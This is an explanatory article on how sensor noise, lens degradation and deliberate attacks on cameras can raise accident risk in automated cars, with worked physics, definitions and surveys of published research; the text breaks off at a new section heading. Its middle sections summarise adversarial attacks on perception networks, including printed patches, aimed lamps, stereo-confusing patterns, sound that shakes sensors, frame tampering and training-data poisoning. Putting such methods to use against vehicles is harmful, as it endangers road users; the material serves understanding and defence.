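# Camera noise in automated driving: how attacks and sensor degradation become accident risk

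## How a camera-based driving system turns light into steering and braking

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car for part or all of a journey. Almost every such system uses cameras, because they cost little and are the only common sensors that pick up colour and print. A laser scanner, for example, can measure the distance to a traffic light but can't detect which lamp is on. But anything that spoils the camera's picture, such as dirt, a low sun, a worn part or a deliberate attack, can also affect the software that drives the car.

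A car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van and comes into the front camera's view 35 metres ahead. At that speed, 13.9 metres a second, the car will reach the pedestrian in about 2.5 seconds unless it slows down. The camera produces a continuous stream of pictures, called frames, and the first frame that contains the pedestrian has to pass through a dozen or so operations before the brakes engage.

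### Capture: from light to numbers

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security and robustness research on car cameras, describes a generic version of the route. The lens focuses light from the pedestrian's coat onto the image sensor, a chip with a grid of up to several million light-sensitive elements. Most modern image sensors use CMOS technology.

Each element of the grid is a small stack of parts. *Optical Image Sensors for Smart Analytical Chemiluminescence Biosensors*, a review for chemists, describes the standard arrangement, in which a tiny lens on top gathers the light, a colour filter passes part of it, and a photodiode underneath converts the photons into an electrical signal. Amplifiers strengthen that signal, and an analogue-to-digital converter measures the voltage and outputs a whole number, the pixel value.

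The filter is necessary because a photodiode measures the amount of light, not its colour. The most common layout, the Bayer pattern, has one red, one blue and two green filters in every block of two by two pixels. Each pixel therefore records a single colour, and software later fills in the other two. Carmakers often use other layouts. Kühr and colleagues list automotive variants in which clear filters replace some of the coloured ones. Clear filters pass more light, which helps at night, but the sensor captures less colour information.

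Capture produces a raw image. Each pixel's value rises in proportion to the light that fell on it (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *ILLRAW*), so twice the light gives roughly twice the value until the pixel is full. The values also contain sensor noise, which is random or fixed variation that does not come from the scene.

Two ordinary features of capture need more explanation, because some attacks exploit them.

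Many CMOS sensors use a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the pixels row by row, each row slightly later than the one above. Different parts of a frame therefore show slightly different moments. If the chip takes 20 milliseconds to get from the top row to the bottom, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 28 centimetres in that time. If the car is also turning, a vertical lamp post appears slanted in the image. *HaRP* (2026), a paper on a new shutter design, describes such damage to both appearance and geometry whenever the camera or the objects move. A lamp that changes brightness during those 20 milliseconds lights some rows more than others, which leaves horizontal bands. A global shutter exposes all rows together, but a rolling shutter is faster because the chip can start scanning the next frame before it has finished the current one.

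High dynamic range (HDR) capture helps when no single exposure suits the whole scene, such as when the pedestrian stands in the shadow of the van while the sun shines on the road behind. A long exposure turns the road into a featureless white patch, and a short one leaves the pedestrian too dark to see. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, describe the common remedy, in which the camera quickly takes several exposures of different lengths and software aligns and combines them, using the short exposures for bright areas and the long ones for dark areas. This only works if the scene and its lighting stay much the same throughout the sequence. Many ordinary LED lamps break that condition because they flicker, too fast for a person to notice, and one exposure may catch the lamp on while the next catches it off.

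Other sensors avoid the delay between exposures by recording bright and dark areas at the same time. *ISETHDR* (2024) simulates an automotive chip in which every pixel contains a large photodetector and a small one. In a scene with strong lens flare, the large detectors saturated over wide areas, while the small ones preserved enough contrast to show a motorcyclist. The combined image also kept a deer visible in a dark part of the scene. What a flashing light can do to a car depends a good deal on whether its HDR camera takes exposures in sequence or simultaneously.

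### Preprocessing: from numbers to the network's input

A raw image looks dark and greenish to a person, and most neural networks have learned from finished pictures. The image signal processor (ISP) therefore converts raw pixel values into a finished colour image. The appendix of *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on object detection from raw images, lists the conventional steps. The ISP subtracts the small signal that each pixel gives in total darkness, then corrects defective pixels. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels. Colour correction follows, and tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into the narrower range of an ordinary image. Sharpening exaggerates edges to offset blur from the lens and from demosaicing. Most ISPs also remove noise, but Wang and colleagues warn that this can erase fine structures, particularly in dark regions.

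Real cars do not follow this list exactly. Some sensor chips do a few of the steps themselves before sending the image down the cable. Manufacturers keep the details of their ISPs secret, so outside researchers usually have to treat the whole stage as a black box.

After the ISP, the system may compress the image, crop it and shrink it to the size the network expects. It normally also rescales the pixel values to a fixed range (normalisation). Shrinking costs detail. The height of an object in the image, in pixels, is

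$$h = \frac{f \cdot H}{Z}$$

where *H* is its real height, *Z* its distance and *f* the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. A camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view has an *f* of about 1,370, so a person 1.7 metres tall at 35 metres is 67 pixels high. Halve the image and the network has 33 pixels to work with, and about 10 across the shoulders. Carmakers do make this trade. When Tesla introduced higher-resolution cameras in 2023, its software at first shrank their images to match what the older hardware produced.

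Tesla may be an exception to the usual chain. The enthusiast site Tesla North reports in *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) that the company feeds raw sensor values straight into its networks, skipping the standard image pipeline. If so, most of the ISP's effects on noise, good or bad, would not apply to those cars, and the network would have to handle the noise itself. Any errors introduced during capture would still reach the network.

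Software further along the chain also uses the finished image to set the exposure and gain for later frames, so a burst of light in one frame can change how the camera captures the next ones.

### Perception, planning and control

A modular system divides the remaining work among separate pieces of software. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes three. The perception module takes in images, and data from any other sensors, and produces a description of the surroundings. The planning module turns that description into a path and a speed, and the control module turns the path into steering and braking commands.

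To perceive a pedestrian, the system first runs a detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds and assigns it a category and a confidence score. The software discards boxes whose scores fall below a threshold, and a tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame. This gives the pedestrian's speed and direction, and lets the system keep tracking an object that the detector misses for a frame or two. The planning software receives a description such as "pedestrian, 35 metres ahead, crossing from the right at walking pace". It calculates that the pedestrian's path meets the car's and produces a trajectory that stops the car before that point. The control software converts that trajectory into brake pressure.

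An end-to-end system replaces most of these modules with one network that learns to go from images to driving. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng takes this approach in its robotaxi. *Роботаксито Yoyo превръща изкуствения интелект в шофьор!*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, describes a single network for vision, language and control, with a reaction time below 80 milliseconds. Engineers can check the log of a modular system to see whether the pedestrian was on the list, but an end-to-end network doesn't have to produce that list, so the first visible sign of an error may be that the car doesn't slow down.

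A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. With hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.8 of its 35 metres to stop. That leaves 21.2 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for everything between the lens and the brakes. A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers about 45 frames in that time, and the car travels 46 centimetres during each frame of delay. On a slippery road, where the car might manage only 4 metres per second squared, it has 0.8 seconds, or about 23 frames. With a reaction time of 80 milliseconds, the car travels 1.1 metres before braking and can still stop in time on either road. It can also stop in time if it fails to see the pedestrian for half a second, though only just on the slippery road.

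### Who supervises, and with which sensors

Failing to detect a pedestrian is less dangerous if a person is also watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 1, the system controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when the system errs. A Level 3 system monitors the road itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. Level 4 needs no driver within a defined domain, such as certain streets in certain weather, and Level 5 would have no such limits.

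Most of the cars are at Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance. By July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions, according to an official quoted in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*. Driverless operation is much rarer but growing quickly, and it leaves no human to catch the system's errors. Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026).

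The other possible check is a second kind of sensor. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. Neither depends on daylight, although rain, snow and fog weaken lidar.

Tesla relies on cameras both in the supervised system it sells to owners and in its robotaxis. It began dropping radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic parking sensors in 2022. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports driverless cars in Texas and Florida, while every Tesla robotaxi in California still had a safety driver in October 2026.

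Xpeng has made the same choice. *Xpeng names its robotaxi Yoyo* (2026) describes a Level 4 car with a "vision-only" system that has no lidar, though a car with that label may still carry radar. *小鹏机器人IRON不使用激光雷达，采取纯视觉方案* (何 and 焦, 2026) reports that the head of Xpeng's robotaxi business gave speed as a reason, saying the system's response time fell by almost half without lidar data to process. In November 2026 the company announced passenger rides with nobody in the driver's seat.

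Waymo, which had around 4,000 robotaxis in autumn 2026, combines cameras, lidar and radar. Its newest design has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024). The previous generation, still in service, has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?*. Waymo (2026) says the new system's lidar and radar provide the necessary redundancy where a camera's view is limited.

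Both approaches have sizable fleets in Texas, where the register of automated vehicles held 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on November 17, 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. A Waymo's laser pulses can still reflect back from the pedestrian even if the camera image is corrupted. A Tesla has to rely on earlier frames and whatever its other cameras cover. People have long disputed whether that is enough, and the answer depends partly on how often and how badly camera images fail.

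### The argument in five premises

The claim that noise in a camera raises accident risk, with "noise" in the broad sense of any corruption of the image, rests on five premises:

1. Noise enters during capture.
2. Enough of it survives preprocessing to reach the network.
3. It changes what the network reports.
4. The error lasts long enough to change the driving.
5. This happens, or someone can make it happen, often enough to matter.

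The argument needs all five to hold, and each can fail independently of the others. A washer may clear the lens before the pedestrian appears. Shrinking the image may average the noise away. Noise that reaches the network may fall on a patch of sky and leave the box around the pedestrian where it was. If the detector loses the pedestrian, it may be for only two frames, which the tracker bridges, and even without a tracker the car would brake only 93 centimetres late. An attack that gets past all of these may still need a combination of position, light level and car model that almost never occurs.

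The premises are called independent here, but they can still be statistically related. For example, mud on a lens satisfies the first premise, and because it stays there from frame to frame, it also partly satisfies the fourth.

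## What separates noise, degradation and attack, and what "imperceptible" means

Most disturbances of a camera image can be sorted by whether someone intended them and whether someone designed them for the network that will process the image. Mud on a lens may look the same in the picture whether it came from a lorry's tyres or from someone's hand, but a person can choose which car to smear and when.

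Sensor noise is neither intended to cause errors nor fitted to the perception module. The same is true of degradation, which is a loss of image quality through wear, dirt, weather, lighting or faults. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the scene, the camera or the image that someone has chosen in order to make the perception module err, whether or not it is fitted to that module. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a similarly broad definition, and notes that many researchers use "adversarial example" more narrowly, for a small alteration to an image that the network would otherwise have handled correctly.

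Tampering varies in how closely it is fitted to the network. Throwing paint at a sign involves no fitting. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internals and can calculate which pixels to change and in which direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the internals but may be able to feed images to an identical car and watch the output, or else develop the attack on a different network and hope that it works on the target.

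A patch optimised against one network often fails against others. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) optimised patches pixel by pixel against nine networks that estimate distance from a pair of cameras. They inserted the patches digitally into recorded street images and tested each one on the other eight networks. The patch caused serious errors on less than a tenth of its own area in 85 to 100 percent of the 72 pairings, depending on which stage of the network they had targeted.

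Intent mostly affects how often a disturbance occurs. Weather, mileage and maintenance determine how often dirt covers a lens, so records can be used to estimate that frequency, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker will do. A disturbance fitted to the perception model can cause an error at a strength where random noise would not, so fitting mostly affects how strong the disturbance has to be.

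The car usually can't distinguish an attack from noise or degradation. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) grades attacks by intensity, and its lowest grade covers errors that look just like benign faults. A system that checks for bad images therefore has to respond to the damage without identifying its cause.

### Cases that strain the definitions

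Mud that someone smears on a camera lens on purpose is a crude adversarial perturbation. A laboratory test with a dirty lens measures the effect of deliberate and accidental mud on detection equally well, but it can't show how often either occurs.

An event that combines degradation and attack can be harder to classify. Suppose someone pushes an obstacle into the road just when the low sun shines into the cameras of oncoming cars. The glare is degradation because nobody caused it deliberately, but the event is an attack because someone chose the obstacle and the timing. Gilmer and colleagues describe a general version, the "test set attack", which works on any system with a non-zero error rate because the attacker alters nothing and relies on an ordinary input that the system gets wrong.

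An attacker can also create glare. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes aiming strong lights at a pair of cameras, leaving bright spots that the depth software matches as a single nearby object. This is an adversarial perturbation that exploits a general weakness of depth estimation. Liu and colleagues note that the attack works reliably only in dim surroundings, so it is not much use when sun glare is a problem.

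The third case is an ordinary fence. A car with two forward cameras can estimate distance by finding the same point in both images. The distance is

$$Z = \frac{f \cdot b}{d}$$

where *b* is the spacing between the cameras, *f* the focal length in pixels and *d* the disparity, the horizontal offset between the point's positions in the two images. Take the focal length of 1,370 pixels from the earlier example and cameras 30 centimetres apart. A fence 10 metres away then has a disparity of 41.1 pixels. If its bars are 10 centimetres apart, they are 13.7 pixels apart in the image. Software that matches a bar with its neighbour instead of itself gets a disparity of 54.8 or 27.4 pixels, and so places the fence at 7.5 or 15 metres.

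Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, express the ambiguity as

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

where *C* is the cost of matching pixel *x* at disparity *d* (a low cost means a good match), *s* is the spacing of the pattern in pixels and *n* is any whole number. Several disparities fit about equally well. Engineers at Intel met the problem in the company's own depth cameras: Zhao, Nie and colleagues, in *Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel® RealSense™ Depth Cameras D400 Series*, warn that fences and wire grids can produce ghost objects that appear closer than the real ones. One of their remedies is to discard a depth value when the second-best match is nearly as good as the best.

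The fence causes an ordinary perception error, which would remain even with a perfect camera. It isn't an attack, because nobody intended it to confuse a car or optimized it against a network. The image is also sharp and clean, which rules out sensor noise and degradation. The error therefore doesn't belong in a count of the accidents that camera noise causes.

Patterns that disrupt stereo depth estimation can also be made deliberately. Liu and colleagues searched about 44,000 simple patterns and found that the most disruptive tended to share dense holes, repeating blocks and sharp edges. They then drove a ground vehicle towards a panel with these features. The estimated disparity was seriously wrong on 91 percent of the panel's pixels at 2 to 4 metres, and on 22 percent at 8 to 10 metres. The panel is an attack because someone searched for the pattern and put it there, even though a garden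 centre could sell the same lattice for ordinary use.

Only some repeating patterns mislead stereo networks. When Xing and colleagues placed a plain repeating patch 7 metres from the cameras, a modern stereo network estimated 7.1 metres. With regular gaps between the repeated blocks in both directions, the estimate rose to 14.1 metres. Single-camera networks also misjudge depth. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2022) reports that several of them placed an ordinary horizontal crossbar in a photograph at completely the wrong distance. When the same photograph was turned upside down, they got the depth of the crossbar right but the depth of people wrong. The researchers suspect that the training images contained no horizontal bars.

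### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

Descriptions of camera attacks often call them imperceptible, which can mean at least four things.

The oldest use concerns pixel changes too small for a person to see in the image. Researchers usually enforce this with an L-infinity bound, which limits the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here *δᵢ* is the change to the *i*-th value and *ε* is the limit. In an 8-bit image, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. With a limit of 4 levels, written 4/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124, a change of at most 1.6 percent of the full range. The bound does not limit how many values change, so an attacker may alter all of them at once.

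The size of the change in pixel values is a rough guide to what people can see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change, because values along a sharp edge may jump by 200 levels. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes designed to mislead networks also influence human judgements, even though people would dismiss such changes as a camera artefact.

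In a second sense, "imperceptible" describes light that the eye cannot register. Human vision covers wavelengths of roughly 380 to 700 nanometres, and camera sensors can respond beyond that range, as Chi, Msahli and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*. An infrared lamp can therefore look dark to a pedestrian and bright to a camera. Flicker too fast for the eye to see can also leave strong bands in a rolling-shutter image. A person at the scene would not notice either one, but would see its effect in the recorded image, where the pixel changes may be very large.

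People also use "imperceptible" for objects that are in plain view but look innocent, such as a patch that resembles a stain. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) presents attacks that imitate natural damage to signs. A driver might see the damage clearly without realizing that it is an attack.

Finally, a disturbance may go unnoticed at the roadside even though it plainly damages the image. Sound strong enough to shake a sensor can blur the picture without a visible sign in the street. This case overlaps with that of infrared light, except that a person could in principle notice the cause but misses it, perhaps because it is far away, brief or out of earshot. In a driverless car, there may also be nobody watching the camera feed.

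Results obtained under one meaning of "imperceptible" may not hold under another. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard image classifier on six photographs. The classifier recognised five of them, both as digital files and after printing. A common white-box attack, with perturbations limited to 4/255, cut the score on the digital files to zero. After the researchers printed the altered images on an office laser printer and photographed them with a phone, the classifier recognised three, because this process had destroyed much of the perturbation.

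The researchers then adjusted the attack using photographs of printouts. With the same limit on pixel changes, the classifier got none of the printed images right, but it now got three of the digital files right. Small pixel changes can therefore still work after printing and photographing, but only if someone adjusts them for that process, and six photographs are too few to show how reliably they work. In a driving simulator, a patch with pixel changes limited to 8/255 cut an object detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 43 to 4 percent.

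Chi and colleagues state that physical attacks can't introduce pixel-level changes into the real world. Printouts are a limited exception, because an attacker can print a faintly altered poster but can't make the same kind of change to the sky, the road or the other cars.

Defences against one kind of change don't carry over to other kinds either. Gilmer and colleagues tested a system for reading handwritten digits that no one had broken within its L-infinity bound. When they changed the background freely but left the digit intact, the defence failed every time. A network that withstands every change of up to 4 levels per pixel may still fail on an infrared spot or a printed patch.

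### The data-access objection

To alter every pixel of a live image by a few intensity levels, an attacker needs access to the data somewhere between the sensor and the network. Liu and colleagues call such real-time injection infeasible in the physical world. An attacker who had that access could also freeze the picture, replace it with earlier footage of an empty street or, from some positions in the car's electronics, interfere with the brakes, and so would have little reason to make changes too small to see.

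The objection also applies to road signs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign takes no expertise and works in any light, whereas a subtle adversarial sign takes effort to make and may fail on the actual car. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example.

One reply is that the attacker's access may be partial. A supplier's employee, or someone who tampers with a replacement part, might control the camera module but have no route to the brakes. Encryption further along wouldn't help, because a tampered module could send its false image through a secure link. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that attacks upstream of authentication and encryption can bypass them. Partial access explains why an attacker might not use the brakes directly, but not why they would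 choose tiny changes over a false picture. Being able to read data is also different from being able to alter it. Liu and colleagues cite a hacker who extracted the inputs and outputs of a Tesla's depth network in 2021, which would help someone design a printed patch but would not by itself put altered pixels into another person's car.

Stealth is a better reason for small changes, but it only requires an image that looks plausible, which allows far larger changes than 4 levels. An investigator has only the recorded frame and no clean original to compare it with. A frozen or blank image, however, may trigger a warning and will look odd to anyone who reviews the recording after a crash. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can offer deniability and last longer before discovery.

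The most convincing reply is to treat the bound as a worst-case test that assumes no attacker. Random noise samples a few of the possible small changes, while an attack algorithm searches for the most harmful one, so a failure reveals a weakness that ordinary testing might miss. A pass is less informative, because a stronger algorithm might still find a failure and because real noise can exceed the bound. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 2 levels exceeds 4 levels at a few percent of pixel values. Gilmer and colleagues add that the test's inventors meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would generalise, but that so far the solutions don't seem to.

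The objection therefore shows that small pixel changes are an unrealistic model of an attack by a stranger at the roadside, though they could still apply in the narrow case of a compromised camera. It doesn't affect their use as a test. Digital experiments of this kind are evidence that noise can change a network's output, but they provide almost no evidence of how often that happens on a road.

### Where a disturbance enters

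Chi and colleagues first divide camera attacks by whether the attacker acts on the vehicle or on its surroundings. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) groups attacks by target sensor, software module, mechanism and objective, which helps to show gaps in research, such as radar. Grouping by point of entry is more useful for tracing noise through a car, because the point of entry determines which later steps the disturbance must survive and what access an attacker needs. This grouping also works for faults that have no attacker.

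| Point of entry | Without intent | With intent | Access an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Faded sign, low sun | Printed patch, lamp aimed at the car | A place near the road |
| Lens | Mud, scratches, condensation | Smeared mud, a sticker on the glass | Contact with the car |
| Sensor | Heat, worn-out pixels | Sound that shakes the sensor | Equipment within range |
| Data link | Loose connector, lost frames | Altered or replaced frames | The wiring or camera module |
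| Software | Faulty update, wrong setting | Tampered image processing or network | Code, updates or training data |

A disturbance belongs to the stage where something first departs from normal. A lamp aimed at the car therefore counts as a change to the scene, even though its light may scatter inside the lens and saturate the sensor.

A patch on a sign has to remain effective through the optics, sensor and ISP, and its apparent size and angle change as the car approaches. Zhang and colleagues give this as a main reason such attacks are hard to sustain against a moving car. A smear on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves. Changes made to frames on the data link bypass the optics and sensor, and if the ISP is inside the camera, they also bypass its noise removal.

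An attacker can compromise the software long before a journey begins. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, include attacks on data collection and training, where someone plants examples that teach the network a hidden error. The network can then make that error even when the camera image is flawless, so cleaning the image would not help. Other attacks combine two points of entry, such as one listed by Zhang and colleagues that pairs a printed patch in the scene with sound directed at the camera.

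## How wear, dirt and bad light add noise to the image

Every camera image contains some noise, so the first premise of the argument, that noise enters during capture, holds for every frame. Random noise typically shifts a pixel value by about one percent in bright daylight, but it can shift the same pixel by 16 percent on an unlit street, even before dirt or wear adds more.

### Random noise in the sensor

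During an exposure, photons release electrons from the silicon in a pixel, and these electrons make up its electrical signal. Photons arrive at random moments, so two equal exposures of the same object rarely collect the same number. If the average is *N*, a count typically differs from it by about the square root of *N*. This variation, called photon shot noise, follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent random events. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) describes it as a fundamental limit, which even a perfect sensor can't avoid.

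Heat also releases electrons, even with the lens covered. This dark current adds an average of *D* electrons during an exposure. The camera can subtract that average, but not the random variation of about √*D* electrons around it. The amplifiers and the converter then add read noise, an error of about *r* electrons that doesn't depend on the light.

The three sources are independent, so the squares of their typical errors add up. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides the signal by the combined noise:

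$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + D + r^2}}$$

The European Machine Vision Association's standard for testing cameras, EMVA (2021), uses an equivalent formula with a small extra term for rounding to whole numbers.

Suppose a pixel on the pedestrian's coat collects 10,000 electrons by day, with *D* = 5 and *r* = 3. The noise is √10,014, or about 100 electrons, and the SNR is about 100. At night the same pixel collects 50 electrons. The noise is now √(50 + 5 + 9) = 8 electrons, and the SNR is about 6.

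These quantities are realistic. *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Samsung car sensor whose photodiodes hold 10,000 electrons. Its read noise is 0.83 electrons, but using that value instead of the 3 assumed here raises the SNR in the night example only from 6.3 to 6.7. With no dark current or read noise, 50 electrons would give an SNR of 7.1. Most of the noise in a dark scene comes from the light itself, so better electronics can't remove it.

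A night image needs brightening to be useful. To bring the coat up to level 100 of 255, the camera has to assign two levels to every electron, which turns 8 electrons of noise into 16 levels. About four in five pixels then have an error larger than the 4-level limit from the earlier attack example. By day, the same coat at level 100 has only 1 level of noise. Brightening multiplies signal and noise alike, so it doesn't change the SNR. If the wall behind the pedestrian gives 40 electrons, it ends up at level 80, and the network can't reliably distinguish coat from wall using a single pixel. It can still combine the many pixels that cover the pedestrian, because their random errors partly cancel.

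A longer exposure improves the SNR. Doubling it in the night example gives 100 signal electrons and 10 dark ones, and raises the ratio to 9.2. But the frame rate limits how long the exposure can be. *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021) gives a maximum of 33.3 milliseconds at 30 frames a second and 16.6 at 60. Deegan and Jones, in *Optimizing camera exposure time for automotive applications*, treat the choice of exposure as a trade-off between SNR and motion blur. If a car with the same camera as before is travelling at 50 km/h, a road sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves about 20 pixels across the image during a 33-millisecond exposure, and about 6 during an 11-millisecond exposure. An object straight ahead hardly moves in the image.

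### Fixed patterns and heat

Some noise stays the same from frame to frame. Pixels differ in sensitivity, typically by 1 to 2 percent according to *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors* (Konnik and Welsh, 2014). One percent of 10,000 electrons is 100, as much as the shot noise in the daytime example. At night it is half an electron, which hardly matters. Pixels in a column of a CMOS sensor also share an amplifier, so small differences between amplifiers appear as vertical stripes. Engineers call all this fixed-pattern noise, though EMVA prefers "nonuniformity" because the pattern doesn't fluctuate. A camera can measure the pattern once and correct for it, as long as it doesn't change.

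According to Konnik and Welsh, the dark signal doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming. If it doubles every 8 °C, warming the sensor in the night example by 40 °C raises *D* from 5 electrons to 160. The SNR falls from 6.3 to 3.4, and the noise in the brightened image rises to 30 levels. The actual figures depend on the chip, since EMVA found that many modern CMOS sensors no longer follow a simple doubling rule and dropped the rule from the standard.

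Dark current also varies between pixels, typically by 10 to 40 percent according to Konnik and Welsh. With 160 dark electrons, a variation of 25 percent is 40 electrons, while the random fluctuation is only 13. The variation between pixels grows in proportion to the dark current, but the random fluctuation grows only with its square root, so the variation becomes the larger of the two once the sensor is hot enough. *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements of this effect in a sensor built for −40 to +125 °C. Above 80 °C, the uneven dark signal from the part of the pixel that converts charge to voltage was much larger than its random component. Changes in manufacturing cut the unevenness about 28-fold. Heat also gave the colours a slight tint, which ordinary white balancing can remove.

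Hot HDR sensors also get noisier in some fairly bright parts of the image. The Samsung chip combines a large and a small photodiode in each pixel, and the SNR dips where the image switches from one to the other. Yoo and colleagues kept the SNR at the lowest dip above 25 decibels at 105 °C, which is a ratio of about 18, or noise of 5 or 6 percent.

Even a good sensor chip can produce a noisy image, because the dominant noise in cars often comes from the circuitry around the sensor and from the vehicle itself, according to *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications* (2020).

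### Damage that doesn't average out

Averaging several frames reduces random noise because the noise differs in every frame. It doesn't help with most degradations, such as mud on the lens, which block, bend, scatter or smear the light before the sensor measures it.

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) was an early attempt to list camera failures systematically. Ceccarelli and Secci used failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for working out how each part of a device can fail, why, and with what result. They divided the camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and ISP, and identified 26 failure modes. Some, such as water in the electronics, leave no image at all. In one rare failure, a lidar's laser damages the image sensor and leaves bright lines across the picture. The method normally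 also ranks failures by risk, but Ceccarelli and Secci found no reference data that would support credible ratings.

The more common degradations differ in how fast they appear, which largely follows from their causes.

| Degradation | Cause | Look of the image | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare and scattered light | Sun or headlights reflecting inside the lens or off a dirty surface | White patches, a row of coloured spots, a pale veil | Sudden, as at a tunnel exit |
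| Fog | Droplets in the air scatter light | Distant objects fade into grey | Gradual, or sudden at the edge of a fog bank |
| Water on the lens | Rain or spray | Streaks, smears, local blur | Seconds |
| Dirt | Dust, mud, road salt | Dark or blurred patches that stay put | Slow film or sudden splash |
| Scratches | Gravel, abrasive cleaning | Lines or web-like patterns | Sudden chip or slow wear |
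| Defocus | Lens out of position | Softness without a direction | Slow loosening or sudden impact |
| Motion blur | Movement during the exposure | Smearing along the direction of movement | Sudden, and usually brief |
| Dead pixels | Failed sensor elements | Black dots, occasionally whole lines | Each sudden, with numbers growing slowly |
| Condensation | Sharp drop in outside temperature | Haze and halos | Minutes |
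| Ageing | Worn electronics, degraded lens, loosened mounting | More noise, less clarity, a shifted view | Years |
| Heat | Hot weather, nearby electronics | Grain, fixed speckle, a slight tint | Minutes to hours |

Fog is unusual because the damage depends on distance. In even fog, the contrast of an object falls exponentially:

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}$$

where *C₀* is the contrast close up, *d* the distance and *β* the density of the fog. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains. With 100 metres of visibility, the pedestrian at 35 metres keeps 35 percent of the original contrast, and one at 70 metres keeps 12 percent. Software can stretch the contrast again, but that enlarges the noise by the same factor.

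The position of dirt on the lens matters more than its area. The pedestrian at 35 metres is 67 pixels tall and about 20 wide, so a patch covering 0.15 percent of a 1,280 by 720 image is enough to hide that person completely, while the same patch over the sky would do no harm. Dead pixels are less serious. Ceccarelli and Secci expected a single one to leave the image usable, and many ISPs fill them in using neighbouring pixels.

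### Sorting the causes

A list of failures doesn't help a manufacturer decide which combinations to test. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, sort the causes into five groups, each of which points to a different stage in a camera's life:

- Piece-to-piece variation arises in the factory, for example when the lens and sensor are slightly out of line.
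- Change over time covers ageing electronics, a deteriorating lens and a mounting that vibration has loosened.
- Usage includes scratches, contaminants, obstructions and knocks.
- Environment includes extreme temperatures, low light and a saturated sensor.
- System interaction covers trouble from the rest of the car, such as an unstable power supply, electromagnetic interference or a windscreen that bends the light.

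The scheme comes from *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which identified 30 noise factors. Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 in a table and record whether each changes the brightness of pixels, their position or both. They leave out factors that only slow the frame rate or drop frames. The table includes malicious attacks under system interaction but has no separate entries for fog or rain.

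Each factor has two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for a scratched lens. After removing impossible combinations, Shahbeigi and colleagues count 72 situations in the first group and 36, 108, 12 and 24 in the other four. Combining all five groups would give about 80 million, which is too many to test, and they leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work. Testing each factor alone isn't a reliable substitute, because when Li and colleagues applied an obstruction and windscreen distortion together, the loss in detection performance differed from the sum of the separate losses.

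### Making bad images to order

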